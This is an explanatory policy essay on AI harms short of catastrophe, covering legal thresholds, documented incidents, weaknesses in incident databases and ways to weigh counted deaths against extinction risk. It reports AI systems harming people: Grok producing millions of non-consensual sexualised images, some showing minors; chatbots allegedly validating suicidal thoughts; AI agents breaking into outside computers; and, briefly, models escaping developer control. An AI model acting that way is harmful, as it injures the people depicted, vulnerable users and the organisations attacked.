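# How policy should treat AI harms short of catastrophe

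## What are AI harms short of catastrophe, and why are they a separate policy question?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people on very different scales. At one end, a car's driving software injures a pedestrian, or a lender's scoring program rejects an applicant it should have accepted. At the other end are scenarios in which AI causes human extinction. Intermediate harms are the deaths, injuries, frauds and lasting damage to people's lives that fall between these ends, serious enough for public policy but below the level that a law or an analyst calls catastrophic.

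A practical reason to treat intermediate harms separately is that they leave room for trial, error and repair. After a fatal car crash, investigators can look for the fault, a court can order payment to the family, and a regulator can change the rules for future cars. Nobody can do any of this after human extinction. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a literature review from the French Center for AI Safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that the gravest risks demand prevention because humanity would get no chance to learn from the failure. With intermediate harms, policymakers have more instruments to choose from and more to disagree about.

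### From one injury to extinction

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, ranks AI harms by severity using almost no numbers. Perset and Aranda (2024) set out the levels in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* after reviewing more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. The lowest level is an AI incident, in which an AI system leads to an injury to someone's health, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A single death makes the incident serious. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope, so the same number of deaths could be a disaster for an island town but not for a large country. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, counts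 as a hazard.

People often confuse the two terms above these rungs, catastrophic risk and existential risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance of a very large loss from which humanity could recover. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The boundary between the two is fairly clear in principle, but laws, companies and researchers set very different thresholds for how large a loss must be to count as catastrophic.

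California sets a low threshold for catastrophe in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which its governor signed in September 2025. It is the first American law on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models), according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be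 murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A diagnostic program that caused 200 deaths by misreading scans would fit none of these categories.

The number changed while the bill was before the legislature. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives it as more than 100 people, and a later analysis, written after amendments, gives it as more than 50. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 50 people and $1 billion in New York's RAISE Act.

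Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a higher threshold in the first version of its safety policy, which gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that such figures lacked rigorous justification and that a company could argue for a higher threshold simply to keep its own system in a lower risk class. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized one developer's very similar wording as vague because the developer had attached no probabilities to it.

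Researchers set the threshold for catastrophe even higher. In late 2025, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 specialists using a five-level scale of harm. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm ran up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm began above a million deaths or at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion would fit no level. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, though "affects" is much broader than "kills" and their examples include mass unemployment.

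One million is 20,000 times fifty. The table shows how the different definitions would classify four hypothetical events, assuming each is a single incident of a kind that SB 53 lists.

| Deaths in one event | SB 53 | Anthropic's first policy | MIT FutureTech scale | Grey and Segerie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below the line | below the line | substantial | below the line |
| 60 | catastrophic | below the line | substantial | below the line |
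| 5,000 | catastrophic | catastrophic | severe | below the line |
| 2 million | catastrophic | catastrophic | catastrophic | below the line, unless the event affects about 800 million people |

The ratio between the money and death thresholds also varies widely. SB 53 pairs $1 billion with 50 people dead or seriously injured, which is $20 million per person. The MIT survey pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per person. Anthropic's early figures work out to about $100 million per person. Nobody intended these as prices for a life, but the spread suggests that the thresholds come from separate judgements about what sounds very bad, not from a common scale.

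Some harms can't be measured in such numbers. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, which an observer can verify, from intangible harm, which has no material or physical effect. The MIT team, which borrowed from CSET's framework, used descriptions to rate intangible harm and placed "authoritarian lock-in" at the top level, alongside a million deaths. The team acknowledges in its published results, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. The top level also ranges from a million deaths to an existential threat, so readers can't tell whether an expert who chose it had a recoverable loss in mind.

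The surveyed experts gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The researchers caution that small changes to the scale could move individual categories across the 10% mark. They also warn against adding the percentages together, because the categories overlap (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026).

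### Forms and causes

Intermediate harm takes three forms. It can be one severe event, such as a failure in an AI control system that cuts power to a region. It can be a cluster of similar small events, such as thousands of frauds that begin with AI-written emails. Or it can be a standing condition, in which harm continues across many people and no single event marks its start or end. An example is a biased loan system that turns away qualified applicants year after year. The OECD's definition of "incident" covers all three, since Perset and Aranda include an "event, circumstance or series of events" and note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. In ordinary use, the word means only a distinct event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm.

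A little arithmetic shows why the form matters. For deliberate misuse, Anterola and colleagues model the expected harm from one type of attack over a year as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in the year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. A severe event has a large h. A cluster has a small h and an enormous N, and the product can be just as large. The same paper cites FBI figures for 2024: 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Those figures cover all such crime, with or without AI, so they say nothing about AI's share. They do show the shape of the problem. The total is more than 16 times SB 53's money line, while the average complaint, at about $19,300, is some 50,000 times below it. A test that looks at one incident at a time sees only the second number.

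Fraud is also much older than chatbots. To find what AI adds, Anterola and colleagues subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it. The difference, called counterfactual harm, is usually much harder to establish than the total. It is even harder to establish for a standing condition, because there may be no attempts or successes to count.

The same form of harm can have different causes. In misuse, a person deliberately turns an AI system to a harmful end, as when a criminal uses a language model to write deceptive emails tailored to each victim. In a malfunction, the system does something that neither its maker nor its user wanted, as when a self-driving car fails to brake. In harmful design, the product causes harm by working as its maker intended. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, give the example of AI companions, chatbots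 that simulate friendship or romance. Companies design them to maximise engagement, which can lead to excessive use and deeper isolation.

SB 53's legislative findings mention "malicious uses and malfunctions" but not design. Grey and Segerie divide the field into misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and systemic risks that emerge from many actors. Their scheme suits a study of where danger comes from. The division into misuse, malfunction and design is more useful for asking who could have prevented a given harm, though its categories can overlap. If a companion chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, the company may call it a malfunction, while the family's lawyers say that the product was built to hold attention and worked as designed. Bias in a loan system can come from unrepresentative data that nobody checked or from an objective that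 the lender chose.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) takes the recent surge in harmful incidents as a sign that current approaches to prevention may be falling short. A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. For example, better testing can catch a braking fault, but it gives a company no reason to drop a harmful feature that works and earns money.

### Who bears the cost, and when the law steps in

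Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who profit from the activity. Factory smoke is the textbook case. If a companion app earns more the longer its users stay, and a family pays for the therapy afterwards, the therapy bill is an externality of the app. The company has little financial reason to reduce that bill because it doesn't pay it.

The law can shift that cost back in two main ways. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. Advance regulation sets rules that a company must meet before or during deployment, whether or not harm has occurred, such as a duty to test a model before release. These rules often have a threshold, a number or condition that triggers the duty. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that liability also works in advance to some extent, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid it.

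Each approach has drawbacks. Rules in advance require lawmakers to predict the harm, and may forbid too much, particularly when a technology has so many uses. Developers bear the initial cost and typically pass it on to consumers. Waiting for harm lets a society learn what actually goes wrong, but victims bear the loss first and must then seek compensation through a process that can be slow, expensive and uncertain. A remedy also does little good if it arrives a year after a faked video has swung an election.

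Capability risk is the danger that comes from what an AI system can do, regardless of what its maker says about it. A model that can break into well-defended computers is dangerous in the wrong hands whether the company boasts of the ability or plays it down. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts from serving the public interest towards serving the regulated industry or another special interest. People easily confuse the two because a company may profit from talk of danger even when the danger is real. The company's motives are evidence of how far to trust its statements, but finding out what its model can do requires testing it.

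### Two opposite worries

One worry is that attention to extinction leaves intermediate harms unregulated. *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, published by the trade publication PPC Land, drew on the MIT survey to complain of a debate fixated on science fiction "while slower, structural harms accumulate in plain sight". The survey only partly supports this complaint. Its experts rated dangerous AI capabilities as the most severe risk, but overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity and 8th when the experts named the risks that most concerned them. The researchers suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may be more salient, or that the experts may care about things the severity scale does not fully capture.

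The opposite worry is that attention to intermediate harms leaves the risk of extinction unregulated. A legislature that responds to visible injury might act on fraud and self-harm, whose victims can testify, sue and vote, but never on extinction, which has no victims yet. Grey and Segerie report that some researchers prioritize preventing the worst outcomes, even improbable ones, because they are irreversible, alongside work on present harms, and that people disagree about the right balance.

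Both worries assume that work on one kind of harm takes effort away from the other. Curl and Rozenshtein describe one way this could happen. State lawmakers in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems, and the press calls all of it "AI legislation". Colorado's AI Act deals with bias in automated decisions and SB 53 with catastrophe, yet the media call both landmark AI laws. After passing a law on either kind of harm, a legislator could conclude that AI had been dealt with and neglect the other kind.

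The competition for attention matters less if the same effort can reduce harms along the whole range, and the MIT survey offers thin evidence that it can. When its experts imagined that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks, they lowered the expected severity of all 24 risks, from everyday misinformation to weapons. But the researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" undefined, and acknowledge that each expert may have had different policies in mind.

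## What harms of this kind has AI already caused, and how well are they counted?

AI systems have already played a part in road deaths, millions of sexualised images and wrongful decisions about medical care. Families also blame chatbots for suicides and killings. Confidence in each of these claims depends on whether an AI system was involved and whether the harm would have happened without it. Records are often enough to answer the first question. The second is easy to answer for some harms but close to impossible for a single suicide.

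### Wrongful decisions by public bodies

The evidence is strongest where somebody can rerun the calculation. Arkansas introduced an algorithm that used people's answers to a health questionnaire to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would get under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Many people then lost much of their care although their health had not changed. Hoffmann recounts that neither the agency nor the software vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. The program mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it had miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the scheme.

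An auditor can run the old questionnaires through a corrected program to work out the hours each person should have had, then subtract the hours that person got. This gives the number of missing hours, but finding out what happened to people during those hours would require medical records.

In Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for impostors who sat an English exam on behalf of visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result was invalidated, and they still invalidated more than half of the tests. The government then cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers trusted the software too much, and a 97% flag rate should have made them doubt it. But the rate doesn't show how many candidates had cheated, so we can't calculate the number of wrongful cancellations by a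 similar subtraction.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly from its own X account. Nobody disputes that an AI system made these images, but they are hard to count, and one figure is widely repeated without its original source.

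*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) credits the European non-profit AI Forensics with a count of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour "at peak", but the group's two reports of January 2026 contain no hourly figure. The number matches a count by Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, reported in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Oh analysed the 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, compared with an average of 79 an hour on the other five leading websites for such material. The story does not describe that day as the peak.

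It probably wasn't. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million images sexualised women. That averages about 8,300 an hour over the nine days, which is above Oh's figure for one day.

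The same article reports a separate estimate of just over three million from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that studies online abuse, based on a random sample of 20,000 images. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first of the AI Forensics reports, also covers 20,000 images, mostly from the days before the surge. The four shares differ partly because the researchers counted different things.

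| Count | Images from | What it counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | early January | sexualised images | 85% |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in swimwear | 65% |

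None of these counts measured consent. In Bouchaud's data, 97.5% of the replies that called on Grok came from someone other than the original poster, which suggests that consent was usually missing. But that figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions.

The numbers for children need the most care. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. The sampling error on a count of 101 is about 20% either way, which gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500 if the reviewers judged ages correctly. Bouchaud reported that 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but most of those people were fully dressed, so that figure measures something different. A manual check of that group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample.

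X restricted image generation to paying users around 9 January and announced further limits a week later. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. Such a rapid fall is good evidence that the company could have prevented much of the harm on X. Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual images in private, so outsiders cannot sample them.

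### Deaths involving driver-assistance systems

Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, which steer the car and control its speed while the human driver must watch the road and stay ready to take over. When NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers "played an apparent role". Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* puts the death toll at 14. The regulator also found that Autopilot's controls and warnings were in some circumstances too weak for a system that needs constant supervision, and Tesla recalled every vehicle with Autopilot.

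Crash investigators can often say that a system contributed to a death, but rarely that it was the only cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) examined two fatal crashes from 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which drivers were using the BlueCruise driver-assistance system. The records showed that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in the final moments before either crash. The NTSB concluded that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes, but it also named alcohol-impaired driving among the safety issues, so either a sober driver or a better system might have braked in time.

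These investigated cases do not give a national total. Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a report is not a finding of fault. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the resulting data may not represent all crashes, because a manufacturer can report only what it knows about. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, points out that Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when investigators called. A company whose cars transmit detailed crash data may therefore appear more dangerous than one whose cars transmit nothing.

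Manufacturers also don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. Suppose one company reports 10 fatal crashes over a billion miles and another reports 5 over 100 million miles. The second company has half as many crashes but five times the crash rate. Even correct rates wouldn't show whether the software prevents more crashes than it causes, because prevented crashes aren't reported. Finding that out would require a comparison with unassisted drivers on similar roads.

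### Deaths that families attribute to chatbots

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in 2025, citing chat logs in which they say ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denies that it caused the death and blames misuse of ChatGPT, which it says directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and agree with a despairing thought in the next.

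The newspaper lists other suits against the company. One concerns a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and another concerns a shooting at Florida State University that left two people dead. The newspaper also mentions four wrongful-death suits reported in November 2025 and a suit by eight states over harm to children, reported in October 2026. In the fatal cases, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused the deaths. The deaths themselves are beyond dispute, but some of the allegations may prove weak. One man says that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence.

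OpenAI holds data on a much larger group than the people in these lawsuits. Its post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The categories overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

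Later writers have mixed up these figures. Gomez and colleagues write that about 0.07% of weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation". In OpenAI's post, the 0.07% covers only psychosis and mania. With the same number of users, the 0.15% who show signs of suicidal planning would be more than a million people, about twice the 500,000 that Gomez and colleagues give for all three conditions. With the 900 million users that Hindustan Times cites, it would be 1.35 million.

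The estimates themselves are also uncertain. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms for its detection system to find enough real cases. When a condition is rare, even a small rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real cases. If 700 of a million users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a system that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would produce 999 false alarms. OpenAI published no error rate for its detector, so outsiders can't correct the estimates.

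The figures also don't measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Some people in any large population have suicidal thoughts, and some of them will type those thoughts into a chatbot. The chatbot's replies are more relevant. OpenAI says an update led to a 65% drop in the rate of replies that fell short of its own standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. But a relative reduction doesn't show how many poor replies remain, and the post gives absolute failure rates only for tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult.

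### Looking for a 1% increase in suicides

A calculation shows how large an effect could go unseen. Suppose that 1.2 billion people use a chatbot and that they die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the figure usually given for the world as a whole. Then

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000

of them would die by suicide each year, with or without AI. If the chatbot raised the rate by 1%, there would be 1,080 extra deaths. If it lowered the rate by 1%, because it talked some people into seeking help, there would be 1,080 fewer. This is an illustration and not an estimate. Nobody should assume that chatbot users have the world's average rate, or that the effect is 1%, or even that it is an increase.

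In the harmful version, 109,080 users die, and the chatbot made the difference for about one in a hundred of them. Many of the others may also have discussed their despair with it, so a terrible conversation in a family's chat logs would not prove that the person would otherwise have lived. It would be just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that the chatbot is harmless, since the company could truthfully say that no single death proves the chatbot responsible even if it was adding a thousand deaths a year.

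Researchers measure effects of this kind by comparing groups, but suicide is so rare that the groups must be enormous. For two equal groups that differ only in their use of the chatbot, a standard approximation gives the number of deaths the unexposed group must contain:

deaths needed ≈ 7.84 × (2 + x) / x²

Here x is the proportional increase, and the formula is set for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the chatbot doubled the suicide rate, x would be 1, and the study would need about 24 deaths, and so would have to follow about 260,000 people in each group for a year. For a 10% increase it would need about 18 million people in each group, and for a 1% increase about 1.75 billion, which is too many for any trial.

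Other designs could still find larger effects, or effects on outcomes more common than death. Chatbot companies often release a feature or safeguard in stages. If they chose at random which accounts received it first, researchers could compare later signs of distress between those accounts and the ones still waiting. A staggered release across regions would allow a similar comparison using hospital visits for self-harm. Researchers could also compare the chatbot use of people who died with that of similar people who did not. This would cost less but could mislead, because people already in crisis may turn to chatbots more often, which would make the chatbot seem harmful even if it had no effect.

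Comparing each person with themselves at an earlier date avoids part of that problem. If heavy use clusters in the days before a suicide attempt and not in the same person's ordinary weeks, lasting traits such as chronic depression can't explain the pattern, though a sudden setback, such as the end of a relationship, still could. All these designs need usage records that only the companies hold, and most also require linking those records to medical or death records without exposing the people concerned.

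### Why incident databases give no rate

People who want an overall count usually turn to incident databases. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, began in November 2020 and by October 2025 held more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses. Its editors depend on journalism, and Hoffmann warns that the collection therefore over-represents events that grab attention or fit a current debate. For example, journalists are more likely to report a faked celebrity voice than a scheduling program that leaves a shop worker with unpredictable hours.

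The OECD's monitor of AI incidents also draws on news coverage, and it uses AI to write the summaries and to explain why an event counts as an incident or a hazard. This lets it cover a lot of news quickly, but with some loss of accuracy. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) puts the number of non-consensual images at about three million, although CCDH's definition did not involve consent. The summary in OECD's *NTSB Investigates Fatal Ford BlueCruise AI Crashes* (2026) mentions driver distraction but not alcohol. Each entry carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

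Researchers cannot calculate a rate of harm from these databases. They would need to know the amount of use, such as miles driven, conversations held or decisions made, and news reports hardly ever include it. They also cannot use the number of entries as a count of harms, because entries differ in how much harm they cover. The OECD's monitor has one entry for some three million Grok images and one for two car crashes in different cities. Entries in the AI Incident Database also vary, since some record a single event and others follow a journalist's account of many.

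Trends are hard to read for the same reason. Editors added 279 incidents to the AI Incident Database in roughly the first nine months of 2025, nearly a quarter of its total at that point. Wider use and weak prevention may explain the growth, but more press interest in AI would also produce more entries, even if the amount of harm stayed the same. CCDH's work on Grok shows that a better count requires a known total, a random sample and a definition that others could apply.

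### Does more capable AI do more harm?

Even without rates, a collection of cases can show how harm happens. Hoffmann, a researcher at CSET, studied more than 200 incidents and identified six mechanisms. Three are intentional: developers build a harmful system, users misuse a harmless one, or attackers tamper with a system. The other three are unintentional: the system makes errors, the person supervising it fails to step in, or it works properly but in a setting it doesn't suit.

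Chicago's use of ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts the police, is an example of a mismatch between a system and its setting. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency line, and were less likely to arrest a suspect. A test of how well the microphones recognise gunshots would not have revealed these effects.

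Hoffmann then checked the scheme against a random sample of 200 incidents. Errors by the AI system itself were the most common mechanism, with 89 cases. In 48 cases she could not tell whether someone had built the system to do harm or misused an ordinary one, because outsiders rarely know which model a product uses.

Her most important conclusion is that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with what a model can do. She points to the many harmful incidents that involved simple, single-purpose systems. She judged this from cases rather than calculating a correlation, which would require knowing how capable each system was and how much people used it. The database also favours her conclusion because it includes simple algorithms as well as AI. And the sample counts each incident once, whether it involves a rude chatbot or a fatal crash. The evidence does show that a system needn't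 be advanced to do serious damage, since the Arkansas program did little more than turn a questionnaire into a number of hours.

The Grok episode of 2026 fits that view well. Software that could make such images had existed for years, and Hoffmann notes that the AI Incident Database already held dozens of such cases in 2025. Grok was free, easy to use and connected to a social network that published its output at once. These were product decisions, and the number of images fell when X changed some of them. Chatbot deaths are harder to classify. A model has to converse well before anyone will confide in it for months, so capability matters to some degree, but so does the way the company trained it to respond.

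In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations, which took hacking skill that an image generator or a benefits calculator lacks. These intrusions do not overturn Hoffmann's finding, which concerns harms recorded up to 2025, but they show why it may not hold for the next few years. Capability can be a poor guide to how often AI hurts people and still limit how much damage a single system could do. A law that covered only the most powerful models would have missed the Arkansas program and both of the Ford cars. But lawmakers working from the incidents up to 2025 would have written little that applied to intrusions by AI agents.

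## How should deaths short of extinction be weighed against a small chance of far greater loss?

A government with a fixed budget may have to choose between preventing deaths it can count and lowering the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Suppose it can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A, such as better warnings in driver-assistance systems, would almost certainly prevent 200 deaths a year. Programme B, such as protecting the most powerful AI models from theft, would lower by one in a million the chance that all 8 billion people die in a given year. Any government that works on both kinds of harm makes some version of this choice.

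### Expected deaths and what they are worth

The simplest method is to multiply the number of deaths by the change in their probability. The result is a number of expected deaths, an average over everything that might happen. Programme B prevents

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

expected deaths, 40 times as many as A. It does so in an odd way, because in all but one of a million such years B would save nobody, while A would save 200 people every time.

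American agencies put a dollar value on the deaths a programme is expected to prevent so that they can compare its benefits with its cost. The value of a statistical life is the total a group of people would pay for a small cut in each person's risk of death that would save one of them on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, the value is $11.6 million, though that isn't the price of any particular person's life.

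The US Department of Transportation uses this measure to evaluate some of its rules, as it explains in *Economic Values Used in Analyses*. Its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* set the value at $9.6 million, with 2015 as the base year. The department later raised it to $11.6 million, according to the Institute for Safer Trucking's *IST Statement on DOT Increase of Value of Statistical Life*. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2026 edition of the guidance, so the current value may be higher. At $11.6 million per death, A is worth $2.3 billion a year and B is worth $92.8 billion.

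Agencies argue about how to set the price. In February 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance published less than two years earlier, saying that the evidence for it was weak and that it made the agency appear to be inflating benefits to justify the rules it wanted. The price chosen can determine whether a programme is worth its cost, but not whether A is worth more than B, because changing the price changes the worth of both in the same proportion.

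The choice of whose deaths to count makes more difference. If an American agency counted only the country's residents, who number about 340 million, B would prevent 340 expected deaths. That would be less than twice as many as A prevents, instead of 40 times as many, assuming that everyone A saves is American.

The price also makes sense only for small changes in risk. Multiplying it by 8 billion certain deaths gives about $93 quadrillion, which is several hundred times what the world produces in a year and more than anyone could pay. A more sensible estimate is that B is worth $11.60 to each person whose risk it lowers by one in a million. But that sum covers only each person's own survival, and leaves out whatever else is lost when everyone dies at once.

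### A probability nobody can measure

Suppose Programme A prevents 200 expected deaths, and Programme B lowers the chance of an extinction that would kill 8 billion people. B prevents as many expected deaths as A if it lowers that chance by 200 in 8 billion, or one in 40 million.

| Cut in the yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths B prevents | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 8,000 | B |
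| one in 40 million | 200 | equal |
| one in a billion | 8 | A |

No experiment could show which row is true, because researchers would need to observe many millions of worlds like this one, half with the programme and half without. They can estimate A's effect from crash records, although it is already hard to separate the effect of a warning from everything else that affects crashes.

The cut in extinction risk is the yearly chance of extinction multiplied by the share of that chance that B removes. If the chance is one in 1,000, B has to remove one part in 40,000 of it to match A. If it is one in a million, B has to remove 2.5%. If it is one in a billion, B would do less than A even if it removed the danger entirely. People who agree about how well a security measure works can therefore disagree about whether to fund it, because they put the chance of extinction at different levels.

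Programme B could also raise the risk, for instance if strict rules on careful developers let a careless one get ahead. Suppose there is a 60% chance that B lowers the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected number of deaths prevented then falls from 8,000 to 1,600, and at even odds it would be zero.

Critics say that such probabilities are invented, and that multiplying an invented number by 8 billion makes a guess look like a measurement. Anterola and colleagues largely agree when it comes to biological attacks. Sophisticated modern attacks have been so rare that researchers have no record of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can refine their guesses but can't check them against attacks that have never happened.

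This criticism weakens the case for B, but it doesn't show that A is better. Anyone who chooses A to minimize expected deaths is also guessing that B would cut the risk by less than one in 40 million.

### Limits on tolerable risk

Safety regulators often set a limit on the risk that a person or community may face instead of adding up deaths. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), applies this approach to sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. If a risk is intolerable, the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. If it is broadly acceptable, following up-to-date good practice may be enough. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the operator must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE first applied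 the framework to nuclear power and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Many other regulators have copied the one-in-a-million figure.

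Under limits of this kind, the number of people exposed to a risk matters as much as the number of deaths. If the 200 deaths that A would prevent fell among a million people, each person's risk would be one in 5,000, which is unacceptable, but among 300 million people it would be one in 1.5 million, which is broadly acceptable. A chatbot that raised suicides by 1% among 1.2 billion users, as in the earlier illustration, would add 1,080 deaths a year, yet the risk per user would still be just below the one-in-a-million line.

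A regulator could avoid that result by considering the risk to the people most exposed. If all 1,080 deaths were among a million users already in crisis, their risk would be more than ten times the unacceptable level. As a precedent, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators use an F/N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. The limit slopes downwards as N increases, so larger accidents must be rarer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a limit of one accident in 5,000 years for events that could harm 50 or more people, and estimated that about 50 of the country's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it.

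How much rarer larger accidents must be is a moral choice. If an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer, the limit allows the same number of expected deaths at every size. The Dutch nuclear industry requires such an accident to be a hundred times rarer.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly probability under the Dutch rule | Expected deaths a year at that limit |
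|---|---|---|
| 10 | one in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | one in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1 in a million |

The rule therefore tolerates a hundred times more expected deaths from accidents that kill ten people than from accidents that kill a thousand. HSE also gives extra weight to large accidents. In guidance that HSE quotes in *COMAH Safety Reports*, its solicitor tells officials to consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge whether a safety measure costs too much.

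There are good reasons to make the acceptable probability of an accident fall faster than its death toll rises. A large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a town's economy, so the damage grows faster than the number of deaths. But a person loses as much by dying alone as by dying with 999 others, and being stricter about large accidents can direct money away from places where it would save more lives. Regulators also disagree widely about what probability is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

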